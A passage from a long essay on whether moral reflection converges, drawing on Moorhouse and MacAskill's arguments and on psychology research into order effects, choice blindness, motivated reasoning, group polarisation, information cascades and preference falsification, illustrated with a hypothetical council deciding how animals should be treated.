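In the previous section, the urn that sometimes followed the merits had a basin that covered every starting point, while the urn that followed only precedent had no basin. The simulated searches for reflective equilibrium fell between the two. Dai does not claim to know which of the three human reflection resembles.

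### Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. The convergence they have in mind would require most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to want to promote the good whatever it turned out to be. Someone who helps the poor because she thinks this is best lacks that motive if she would carry on after learning that something else was better.

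If realism is true, they expect the correct view to strike most people as weird or even alien, because nothing ties it to what people already want. If accepting a moral claim automatically gives a person some motivation to act on it, as some philosophers believe, people may avoid finding out what morality requires, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If people can accept a moral claim without any motivation to act on it, as other philosophers believe, everyone might learn the truth and ignore it.

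This part of the argument does little to show that reflectors would *disagree*. If realism is true and reflection is a reliable way to find the truth, two councils could reach the same view of hens by different routes and then both fail to act on it. That would be a serious failure, but not path dependence. *Convergence and Compromise* also allows that, on strong forms of realism, people might come to want the good as they reflect. The larger uncertainty is whether reflection would lead to the truth, and the paper gives no independent reason to think it would.

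Their case against subjectivism is more relevant to the council. On the simplest version of subjectivism, the best outcome for each person is whatever she now prefers, and since people prefer different things, society can't converge on all of them. A subjectivist may appeal to idealised values instead, but then she has to say which process of idealisation counts. If one process is correct for everybody, she has accepted the kind of objective standard that made her doubt realism. If each person uses the process she prefers, people may end up with any values at all.

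Moorhouse and MacAskill support this by counting what they call free parameters, meaning choices that neither the facts nor logic would settle. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what sizes and types of brain produce those experiences most efficiently. Derek Parfit remarked that the pleasures of quenching a great thirst, listening to music and reading a tragedy have no distinctive quality in common. People who aren't utilitarians must also decide which other goods matter and how to trade them off, including the exact rate at which more of a good becomes less valuable.

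The process of idealisation leaves choices open too, such as how to weigh simplicity against intuition (see the previous section). People also differ in how far from their present values they are willing to let reflection take them.

An obvious objection is that humans are built alike and drawn to similar experiences. The authors answer that people already value some experiences that don't attract them, such as exhausting exercise, and that shared human preferences are too vague to pick out one best experience from so many. This answer is convincing about the exact details of an ideal future, but less so about whether boiling lobsters alive is wrong, where a vague shared preference might be enough for people to agree.

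### Walkers and hospitals

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people agree as much as they do, even if their values are free to differ, because they have hardly started reflecting. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. In the same way, small differences in how people reflect could lead to large disagreements if they reflect for long enough.

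The picture is a good reason not to infer future agreement from present agreement. But it assumes flat ground, so it isn't evidence of future disagreement. If the walkers started on the sides of a valley and followed the slope down, they would all end up at the bottom, as they would in Dai's basin. We still need to settle whether moral argument guides people toward the same values in this way.

The paper's better argument is about the kinds of things people agree on. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any purpose. One person may think a good life consists only of pleasure, and another that it consists only of getting what one wants. Both will support building a hospital. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of constant bliss in which people have hardly any desires left. The second could consider such a life worse than an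 ordinary one.

The same could happen in the council. Suppose one councillor cares about whether hens suffer and another about whether they can live as hens naturally do. Both vote to abolish cages. Then a breeder offers a hen that enjoys being in a cage, and they discover that they never had the same values.

### Is rough agreement good enough?

How much convergence matters depends on how good a future people are aiming for. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a near-best future is a very narrow target, and that a society could miss it in many subtle ways. They suspect that the best experiences are far better than almost all others. If so, two people who agreed on everything except which experiences are best would each think the other's ideal future lost most of the possible value.

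Someone with lower ambitions for the future can worry less about divergence. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse concedes that more optimistic views are "not totally doomed", and that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be wildly better than the present. A reader there suggests that society should concentrate on moving reliably towards better conditions, since the authors expect it to miss the narrow target. This is a strong objection to treating every divergence as a disaster. But for the council, the choice between filling other planets with farms and leaving them empty is important, and rough agreement that suffering is bad may not settle it.

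Groups that never agree could also bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such bargains are the most likely way to reach a near-best future. In their example, people with ordinary tastes keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take the other galaxies, so both groups get nearly everything they want. But groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes have less to offer each other, and some might extort concessions by threatening to do what others abhor. Bargaining also wouldn't make any group's values less accidental.

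Critics have argued that convergence is more likely than the essay suggests. One reader, OscarD, replied to MacAskill and Moorhouse's (2025) summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, that people have more energy for thinking about ethics as they become richer, happier and wiser. Moorhouse answered that ethics still competes with other ways to spend free time. According to the essay, billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year, although that measures generosity better than it measures careful thought.

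OscarD also proposed that a few people who seek the good could slowly but steadily influence everyone else. Moorhouse replied that false views might spread better than true ones. OscarD thought a weak pull towards the truth would be enough unless being true made ideas less catchy. The urn model with occasional decisions on the merits supports his view, but only over a very long time.

Other commenters expected that after reflection they would want people in general to get whatever those people want. *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison is a good objection to someone who cares only about people like herself, since they may not stay like her, but a weaker one to someone who wants others to be satisfied however they turn out.

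### What would count as evidence

Historians could make the record of moral agreement more informative. Sobel, whom Hassan quotes, asks for a history showing that facts and logic contributed more to that agreement than "force, guile" did. Smith's case would be stronger if societies with little contact with each other had turned against slavery after hearing similar arguments, while slavery was still profitable and before any foreign power intervened. It would be weaker if opinions nearly always changed after economic changes or threats.

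A better test would use several councils with different starting values, the same evidence and no power over one another. If Smith is right, their views should converge as they reflect, even on questions like the treatment of hens, where the victims can't campaign and agreement brings the councillors no advantage. Moorhouse and MacAskill would expect the councils to agree on obvious reforms that require little sacrifice, then diverge. Agreement among humans could come from their shared biology or from a mistake they all make. Agreement with AIs or aliens that started from very different values would be stronger evidence that something other than human nature caused it.

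Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect advanced AI to let each person simulate a vast number of her own possible reflections, each lasting millions of years. A councillor could then give the same arguments to many copies of herself in different orders. If nearly all the copies agreed about taking hens to other planets, the order of the chair's agenda would make little difference to her conclusion. If the copies still disagreed after more time, the order he chose could determine what she ended up believing.

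## Order effects and motivated reasoning in individual judgment

Psychologists test for order effects by showing groups of people the same cases in different sequences. An order effect is a difference in how the groups judge the same case. This method approximates an experiment nobody can yet run, in which copies of one person would receive the same arguments in different orders.

### Trolleys in two orders

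Most early experiments on moral dilemmas used people with no training in philosophy. Some philosophers replied that experts would do better, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave the same dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups.

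One pair of dilemmas came from the trolley problem. In Switch, someone diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and in Push, someone stops it by pushing a man into its path. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that people who read Push first tended to say that pushing was wrong, and then judged flipping the switch about as harshly. People who read Switch first tended to accept flipping the switch, but didn't go on to accept pushing. The order therefore affected whether people saw a moral difference between the two cases.

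At the end, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine is the standard explanation of why one may flip the switch but not push the man. Among philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The gap was wider when a second pair of cases, about whether a reckless act is worse if it happens to do harm, was arranged to favour the same conclusion. When both pairs were arranged to make the cases look different, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were arranged the other way. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

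Schwitzgebel thinks philosophers' skill helped them find principles to justify verdicts that the order of the cases had already influenced. Non-philosophers' views on this doctrine did not depend on the order, and he suspects that many of them didn't see its connection to the trolley cases.

A council could make the same mistake when judging how farmers treat mice. Suppose a councillor first considers a farmer who kills mice to feed a rescued owl, and condemns him. She then considers a farmer whose plough crushes mice, sees little difference, and condemns him too. She concludes that it never matters whether a death is a means or a side effect. A colleague who considers the plough first excuses that farmer, then condemns the one who feeds the owl, and concludes that the distinction matters a great deal. Both now have a principle to apply to thousands of later cases, even after they have forgotten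 which farmer they considered first.

### Expertise and reflection

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), then tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was Switch, and the other was either Push or a variant called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim onto the track. On average, people who read Switch first rated it 3.2 (slightly good), and people who read it second rated it 4.2 (slightly bad), a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The ratings of Push moved by only 0.3 points.

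The share of people who gave both cases the same rating also depended on the order:

| Group and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Specialists in ethics shifted more than other philosophers, although the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on these issues shifted as much as those who didn't.

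Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49. Reflection affected their answers, since 39% rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't reduce the order effect.

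Wording mattered even more than order. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When equivalent options described how many would die, 79% chose it. For non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

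The result about principles replicated less well. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect after reading Switch first, and 62% after reading it second. Only 66 of these philosophers were new to this research and had been in conditions close to the original experiment, which is too few to tell whether the earlier result was a fluke. Other results suggested that verdicts on cases can influence principles. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had read Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had read Drop, although the man's death is a means in both cases. The influence seems real in some settings, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

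### Learning from the first case

Some order effects may be reasonable. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish what they call updating effects from genuine ordering effects. In an updating effect, people answer as they go along, and earlier cases influence later judgments. In a genuine ordering effect, people have seen every case before they answer, and the order still makes a difference. An updating effect is no reason by itself to distrust a judgment, because people may have learned something from the earlier case. For example, a councillor who has just condemned a farmer for killing mice may notice for the first time that ploughs kill mice too.

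Horne and Livengood add that perception, memory and testimony are also sensitive to order, so a rule against trusting order-sensitive judgments would leave people with very little to trust. De Barros (2021) describes a model in which order effects appear even though people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the model, each question is a small experiment in which people learn about their own beliefs by reflecting on them.

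This distinction makes the evidence look weaker. The shift in ratings of Switch is large and appeared in both experiments, but people gave those ratings as they read through the cases, so the shift could reflect updating. Updating explains the shift in endorsement of the doctrine less well, because everyone had read all the cases by then, but that shift did not appear in 2015.

Even so, updating doesn't fully explain why one group treats the two cases alike and the other treats them differently. If people learn from Push that flipping the switch is worse than they thought, those who read Switch first should learn this too when they reach Push. They could then rate Push less harshly, or decide that the two cases differ after all. Schwitzgebel has also replied that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything from a few minutes with trolley cases that would justify changing their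 minds. A better experiment would let people rate both cases again after reading both.

The philosopher Regina Rini found it odd that the order of the questions affected professional philosophers, since they could have repeated the answers they had been giving their students for years. Perhaps many of them had never settled on an answer. That would be less worrying if they knew they were undecided and avoided building theories on those answers, but the philosophers who said their opinions were stable were no less affected by the order than the rest.

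### How long the effects last

Schwitzgebel worries that philosophers' opinions are unstable, and could move one way on one occasion and the other way on the next. He doesn't expect a single pair of dilemmas to have a lasting influence on a philosopher.

A single case can change people's principles for at least a few hours. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people whether a surgeon may kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong. Participants then rated their agreement with the principle that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Their agreement was about 0.8 standard deviations lower than that of a control group who had not read about the surgeon. Six hours later the difference was still about 0.6.

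In a second experiment, some participants didn't see the principle until six hours after reading about the surgeon. They also agreed with it less than the control group did, so the change did not depend on asking them about the principle right away. About two thirds of the participants in each experiment never came back for the later session, though their first ratings were similar to those of the people who returned.

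Horne and colleagues consider this result hopeful because people noticed a conflict between two of their own beliefs and resolved it. Reflective equilibrium requires this kind of adjustment. But the experiment compared people who read different cases, not people who read the same cases in different orders. It shows that one case can have a lasting influence, but not whether an opposing case would later undo it.

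In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) also tested nine language models, all now outdated, on 3,302 dilemmas, each of which became more severe over five steps, and showed them their earlier choices. The models mostly kept favouring the same values, such as care over loyalty, but the strength of these preferences changed. Because the dilemma changed at every step, the study can't show whether the order made any difference.

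### Defending answers one never gave

People can also lose track of what they thought and then argue themselves into a different view. The Swedish psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg study choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice and then give reasons for a choice they didn't make.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that it is wrong to shelter immigrants whom the government has decided to deport. The statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of some statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed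 that sheltering immigrants was wrong now appeared to have strongly agreed that it was admirable. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

Participants failed to correct more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale, they missed about a third. People who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than others. Three judges who didn't know the original ratings read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of the participants had clearly argued against their original view at least once.

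The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually construct their moral reasoning after they have reached a judgment by intuition (quoted in Stanley 2019). The experiment supports his claim about reasoning, since participants constructed reasons for judgments they hadn't made. It doesn't support his claim about intuition because, as Hall and colleagues point out, a strong intuition should have warned participants that something was wrong. Hall and colleagues suggest that argument may influence moral judgment more than Haidt allowed, because participants were in effect persuading themselves.

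They explained the trick to everyone immediately afterwards, so they couldn't tell whether the new views would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this after a week in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In their first experiment, 140 people marked their agreement with political proposals on a tablet, using a scale from 0 to 100. The software moved two of the answers to the opposite side of the scale. One group only read out the displayed answers, while the other also gave reasons for them. Participants accepted 52% of the false answers as their own.

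A few minutes later everyone rated the proposals again. Where people had accepted a false answer, 73% of the new ratings were on the opposite side from the original. After about a week, 41% still were. For answers the software had not changed, the figure was 12%. Compared with cases where people had corrected the answer, the shift was about 17 points for those who had only read the false answer aloud and 26 points for those who had given reasons for it. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results.

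These figures exaggerate the effect somewhat, because people who accepted a false answer were less confident to begin with. A fairer comparison is between all the answers the software changed and all those it left alone, since it chose which answers to change at random. On that comparison, the average shift was about 13 points after a few minutes and 5 points after a week. The extra effect of giving reasons appears only among people who accepted the false answer, and is too small to distinguish from chance when everyone is included. Defending a view plausibly strengthens it, but this experiment is not conclusive.

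The subject matter may affect how long the changes last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) used the same kind of trick with faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, and according to Strandberg and colleagues, preferences were back to normal after a week. This may be because few people have arguments about faces to remember.

This can happen to a council even if no one tricks it. Suppose a councillor misremembers her tentative remark about fish as a firm opinion, and a colleague asks her to defend it. She thinks of three good reasons, and the next week she finds the opinion more convincing because she can remember those reasons.

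### How more thinking can produce better excuses

The participants in these experiments had little to gain from one answer over another, unlike the cattle owners on the council. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished between wanting to reach an accurate conclusion, whatever it is, and wanting to reach a particular conclusion. "Motivated reasoning" usually refers to the second case, where what people want to be true influences how they search for and evaluate evidence.

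Kunda argued that people can believe what they want only if they can find a justification that seems good enough to persuade an impartial observer. In one of her experiments, women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article that said caffeine was dangerous for women. Caffeine consumption made no such difference among men.

People can build a justification by examining unwelcome evidence more carefully than welcome evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in 1992 by giving students a fake saliva test for an enzyme deficiency. The test paper never changed colour. Students who believed this meant they were ill took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test than those who believed it meant they were healthy.

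Suppose a councillor who owns cattle reads 16 studies, eight suggesting that cattle suffer badly on farms and eight suggesting that they don't. Every study has a flaw, and each hour she spends checking a study gives her an even chance of finding it. She welcomes the second group's findings and accepts them without checking. If she spends an hour on each study in the first group, she finds flaws in four and sets those studies aside, leaving eight studies to four. Another hour on each of the remaining four makes it eight to two, and a third hour makes it eight to one.

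Every objection she has raised is correct, and a critic who read her notes would find nothing wrong with them. Her mistake was in choosing what to check, and it gets worse the longer she works. If she had been equally strict with both sides, the evidence would have stayed balanced, with one study on each.

A 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper suggested that this happens in practice. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found more fault with the study it disliked, and both said that their views had become stronger. But Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran larger experiments on the death penalty, gun control and the minimum wage, and found no sign that evidence people disliked moved their views in the opposite direction. People may judge such evidence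 unfairly and still learn a little from it.

### Motivated numeracy

If people use their intelligence to defend what they want to believe, the most skilled reasoners might be the most biased. Dan Kahan, a law professor, and his colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017).

Some participants saw results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks effective at first because 223 is the largest number, but only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the other patients. People who scored well on a test of numerical skill were more likely to notice this.

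Other participants saw the same numbers as data on whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In some versions the correct reading was that crime had fallen more often with a ban, and in others the reverse. People were more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among those with low numerical skill and about 45 among those with high skill. The skilled participants seemed to accept the easy but wrong answer when they liked it, and to do the harder calculation when they didn't.

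Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found motivated reasoning in 2017, but it was no stronger in people with more numerical skill. When they made participants consider both interpretations before choosing, the skilled ones were more willing to accept a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. Thérèse Lind and colleagues gave about a thousand Swedish adults figures on refugees and crime, and found that those with more numerical skill showed less motivated reasoning. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between the two in a large sample representative of the United States.

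It is also hard to separate motives from prior beliefs in such experiments. Someone with good evidence that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to check a table that suggests otherwise, whatever she wants to be true. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook made this objection in 2020.

The evidence that people interpret data in ways that suit their side is fairly good, but the evidence that intelligence makes this worse is weak. Analytical skill clearly helps in some tasks. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people who did well on a test of careful thinking were more likely to notice that an answer was not their own. The cattle owner example is still possible, but only if she was selective about what she checked, and skilled people may not be more selective than others.

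### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

The best evidence that moral argument can overcome self-interest comes from a study Schwitzgebel himself published in 2020 with the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. They assigned 1,332 students in four large university courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant.

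In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52% of larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other.

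The students presumably liked meat, so they had a reason to find fault with the argument, and nobody offered them anything for accepting it. If people reasoned only to justify what they already wanted, the classes should have changed nothing. The same three philosophers again found that meat purchases fell in a later study of 730 students.

But it is unclear whether the students were persuaded by the article, the discussion, the video or a wish to please the teaching assistant. They also read only one side. A class on the best defence of eating meat might have moved them the other way, which would mean that they were responding to the latest argument they had met.

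Changes like this can last much longer than a week. In a separate experiment, Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave students a talk on how meat affects the climate and health, and the students were still buying less meat three years later. These students may have kept the same ultimate values and learned a better way to act on them, like Fred when he hears about box B. The philosophy students are a more relevant example for a council deciding how much animals matter, but there is no equally long record of what they ate.

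### From minutes to years

Most of these experiments took less than an hour, and the participants worked mostly alone. People in a long reflection could return to the same question for decades. Small effects on their judgments would still matter if the effects built up over that time rather than cancelling out.

Order effects might cancel out. A philosopher whose opinion of Switch depends on what she has just read will move in both directions over a career, and her average opinion may hardly change. The effects would build up if she treated each verdict as a precedent, as in the Pólya urn. The experiments provide some evidence for this, since people sometimes choose principles to fit their recent verdicts and may become more attached to views they have defended. But the evidence about principles is inconsistent, and in the first experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, nearly two thirds of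 the average shift disappeared within a week.

The results from professional philosophers are more informative than those from the 15-second delay, because many of the philosophers had thought about ethics for decades. Their results make it hard to believe that long experience of moral argument is enough to remove order effects. However, only a fifth of them claimed expertise on these cases, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect that the philosophers who wrote the classic papers on the trolley problem would not be swayed by the order of the cases.

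Self-interest is a greater danger over long periods because its effects don't cancel out. Every year, a cattle owner has the same reason to doubt that cattle suffer, and even a small bias matters if it is constant. In the urn where one decision in ten followed the merits, the share of decisions for the animal approached 70%. If another one in ten follows the owners' interests and always goes against the animal, leaving eight to follow precedent, the share approaches 35% as reflection continues, wherever it started. If the councillors decided twice as many cases on the merits, that figure would rise only to 47%.

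## How groups change the values of their members

In most of those experiments, people judged cases alone, but councillors reflect together. They hear each other's arguments, watch each other vote, and learn which remarks make colleagues uncomfortable. This can change a councillor's views even if she has nothing to gain from the answer and hears the cases in a fair order.

### Group polarisation

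When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they tend to lean further in that direction afterwards. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Sunstein (2000), a legal scholar, called it a striking statistical regularity that had been largely neglected.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied how group discussion changed the political views of 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in ten small groups, each from a single city, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

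The views within each city also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that the shift appeared even in anonymous statements, so people weren't just trying to impress the group. But the experiment was small and had no mixed groups for comparison, so it can't show how much of the shift came from discussion itself and how much from talking with like-minded people.

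One explanation for polarisation is that like-minded people pool a one-sided set of arguments. Suppose three councillors on a committee are deciding whether hens deserve legal protection. Each starts undecided, then thinks of two arguments for protection and one against. All nine arguments are different, and each is strong enough to double or halve the odds. Before the meeting, each councillor puts the odds at 2 to 1 in favour, or 67%. After sharing everything, they all have six arguments for and three against, so they put the odds at 8 to 1, or 89%.

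In a second committee, each member has thought of one argument for protection and two against. Discussion takes them from 33% to 11%. If all six councillors had met together, they would have had nine arguments on each side and ended at 50%. The councillors reasoned soundly about the arguments they heard, but they overlooked how the committees had been chosen. Whoever chose the committees could have decided both verdicts.

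Another explanation is that people compare themselves with others. A councillor who thinks of herself as unusually compassionate may find that everyone on her committee is just as compassionate. If she wants to stay ahead of them, she has to adopt a stronger view. Wanting to stay ahead gives her no reason to think the stronger view is right. Comparison could also keep changing members' views for longer than argument does, since a committee eventually runs out of new arguments but its members can always compare themselves with each other.

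### Information cascades

Councillors can also mislead each other without any discussion, by voting in turn. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this can happen among rational people in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an informational cascade, each person does best to follow those before her, whatever her own evidence suggests.

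Suppose the council is voting on whether crabs feel pain, and that crabs do feel pain. Each councillor has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time. They vote aloud, one after another, so each hears the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them.

The first councillor votes as her evidence suggests. If the second councillor's evidence agrees with her vote, he votes the same way. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. This gives three possibilities:

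| First two votes | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes (right) | 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) | 48% |
| Both no (wrong) | 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) | 28% |
| One of each | the remainder | 24% |

Suppose the first two councillors both vote yes, but the third councillor's evidence points to no. The first councillor must have had evidence for yes. The second probably did too, but may have voted yes because of the coin toss. Together, their votes slightly outweigh the third councillor's own evidence and leave a 53% chance that crabs feel pain, so she votes yes. She would have voted yes whatever her evidence, so the fourth councillor learns nothing from her vote. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

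If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third councillor is in the same position as the first. A cascade almost always begins within ten votes, and the probability that it is wrong is 28/(28 + 48), or about 37%.

The council is therefore right 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a councillor deciding alone. If 101 councillors shared their evidence and chose the option most of it supported, they would be right about 98% of the time. Even when each councillor's evidence is right 75% of the time, the cascade is wrong 19% of the time.

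Expertise can make a group's decisions worse. If the best-informed councillor votes first, the second should ignore his own evidence and copy her, and everyone else will follow. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that later voters would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second would then use his own evidence. They suggest it may be better for the best-informed people to decide last.

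Something similar seems to happen outside the model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that patients refuse good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue refused those kidneys.

Cascades are also fragile, because a thousand unanimous votes may contain no more information than the first two. One public study can be enough to make the next councillor consult her own evidence again. By the 1992 paper's calculation, when private evidence is right 75% of the time, about ten such studies per thousand votes raise the chance of a correct cascade from 81% to 98%. If public evidence keeps arriving, the council eventually settles on the right answer.

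This is encouraging for questions of fact, but whether a crab's pain matters is a different kind of question. A moral realist might treat each councillor's intuition as evidence that is right more often than not. But councillors with similar upbringings don't have independent intuitions, and it is unclear what the moral equivalent of a new public study would be. For a subjectivist, other people's votes are mainly evidence of what those people value, so a councillor has less reason to copy them.

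### Preference falsification

Unlike the voters in a cascade, who are sincere, some people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification and studies its effects.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains revolutions with a model in which each person weighs her reputation and her integrity when deciding which side to support publicly. Supporting a side helps her reputation more the more popular that side is. Her integrity suffers more the further her public position is from her private one. She ignores the effect on society because one voice makes almost no difference.

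Suppose ten councillors privately want to ban fishing, but the ban is unpopular. Two of them would each speak up if one colleague already had. A third would speak up if two had, a fourth if three had, and so on up to the tenth, who would need nine. Nobody speaks, and the ban appears to have no support. Then one of the first two becomes slightly braver and speaks alone. The other joins her, then the third, and soon all ten have spoken in favour, although only one person's willingness to speak has changed.

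Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. The Shah fell 16 months later. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed.

Hiding a view affects what other people learn, though it doesn't in itself change anyone's values. A councillor who wants to hide her concern for fish convincingly must give arguments she doesn't believe and keep quiet about the ones she does. Kuran's *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* (1993) argues that beliefs people treat as unthinkable tend to disappear from a society's stock of ideas, because new generations learn only what their elders feel safe telling them.

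Suppose 40% of the first councillors doubt that fishing is harmless, but half of the doubters pretend to agree with the majority. If the share of doubters in each new generation equals the share who voiced doubts in the previous one, and half of them also pretend, the share falls to 20%, then 10%, and reaches 2.5% in the fifth generation. It could fall faster, since people may be more reluctant to speak as they become more isolated. It could also stop falling if people rediscovered the doubts, for example by working on a trawler. The risk of losing doubts this way is greatest on subjects people know about mostly from others.

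There is good evidence that people hide their views. Braghieri (2024) found that college students reported different attitudes on sensitive political topics in public than in private (*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*). According to Orlando's *Political opinions under pressure*, the public statements were 30 to 50% less informative.

In an experiment described in Fiorin's dissertation, people could earn a bonus by authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They were less likely to authorise the donation if they expected the surveyor to see their decision. This difference disappeared when they came to think Donald Trump was more popular, as Kuran's model would predict.

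Neither experiment tested whether the listeners' values then changed. Kuran's evidence for this change is mostly historical, including studies of communism in Eastern Europe and the Indian caste system, where the effect of what people left unsaid is harder to isolate.

### The same debate in parallel worlds

All three mechanisms could let a few early speakers determine what a group ends up believing. Experimenters can't rerun history to see whether a different start would have led to a different result, so they have created small societies and compared them.

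The model for this work is a study of musical taste, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some chose independently. The others were randomly assigned to eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

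When people could see how many times each song had been downloaded, popular songs became more popular, and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger when the songs were listed in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, if quality means popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

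In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity figures partway through, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to politics. In the first experiment, the researchers divided 2,271 Democrats and Republicans among ten worlds and asked whether they agreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as the use of robot lawyers. In eight of the worlds, but not the other two, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far.

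The gap between the parties more than doubled when people could see this information, but which side each party took varied between worlds. Thirteen of the 20 statements won more support from Democrats in some worlds and from Republicans in others. For example, Democrats in one world supported a statement about students' character that Republicans opposed, while in four other worlds Republicans supported it and Democrats opposed it. Someone in any one of these worlds could easily have concluded that the statement expressed a deep Republican or Democratic value.

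The first ten people's answers predicted the answers of everyone who came later well, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation with the views of people who answered without seeing the parties' positions was only 0.18.

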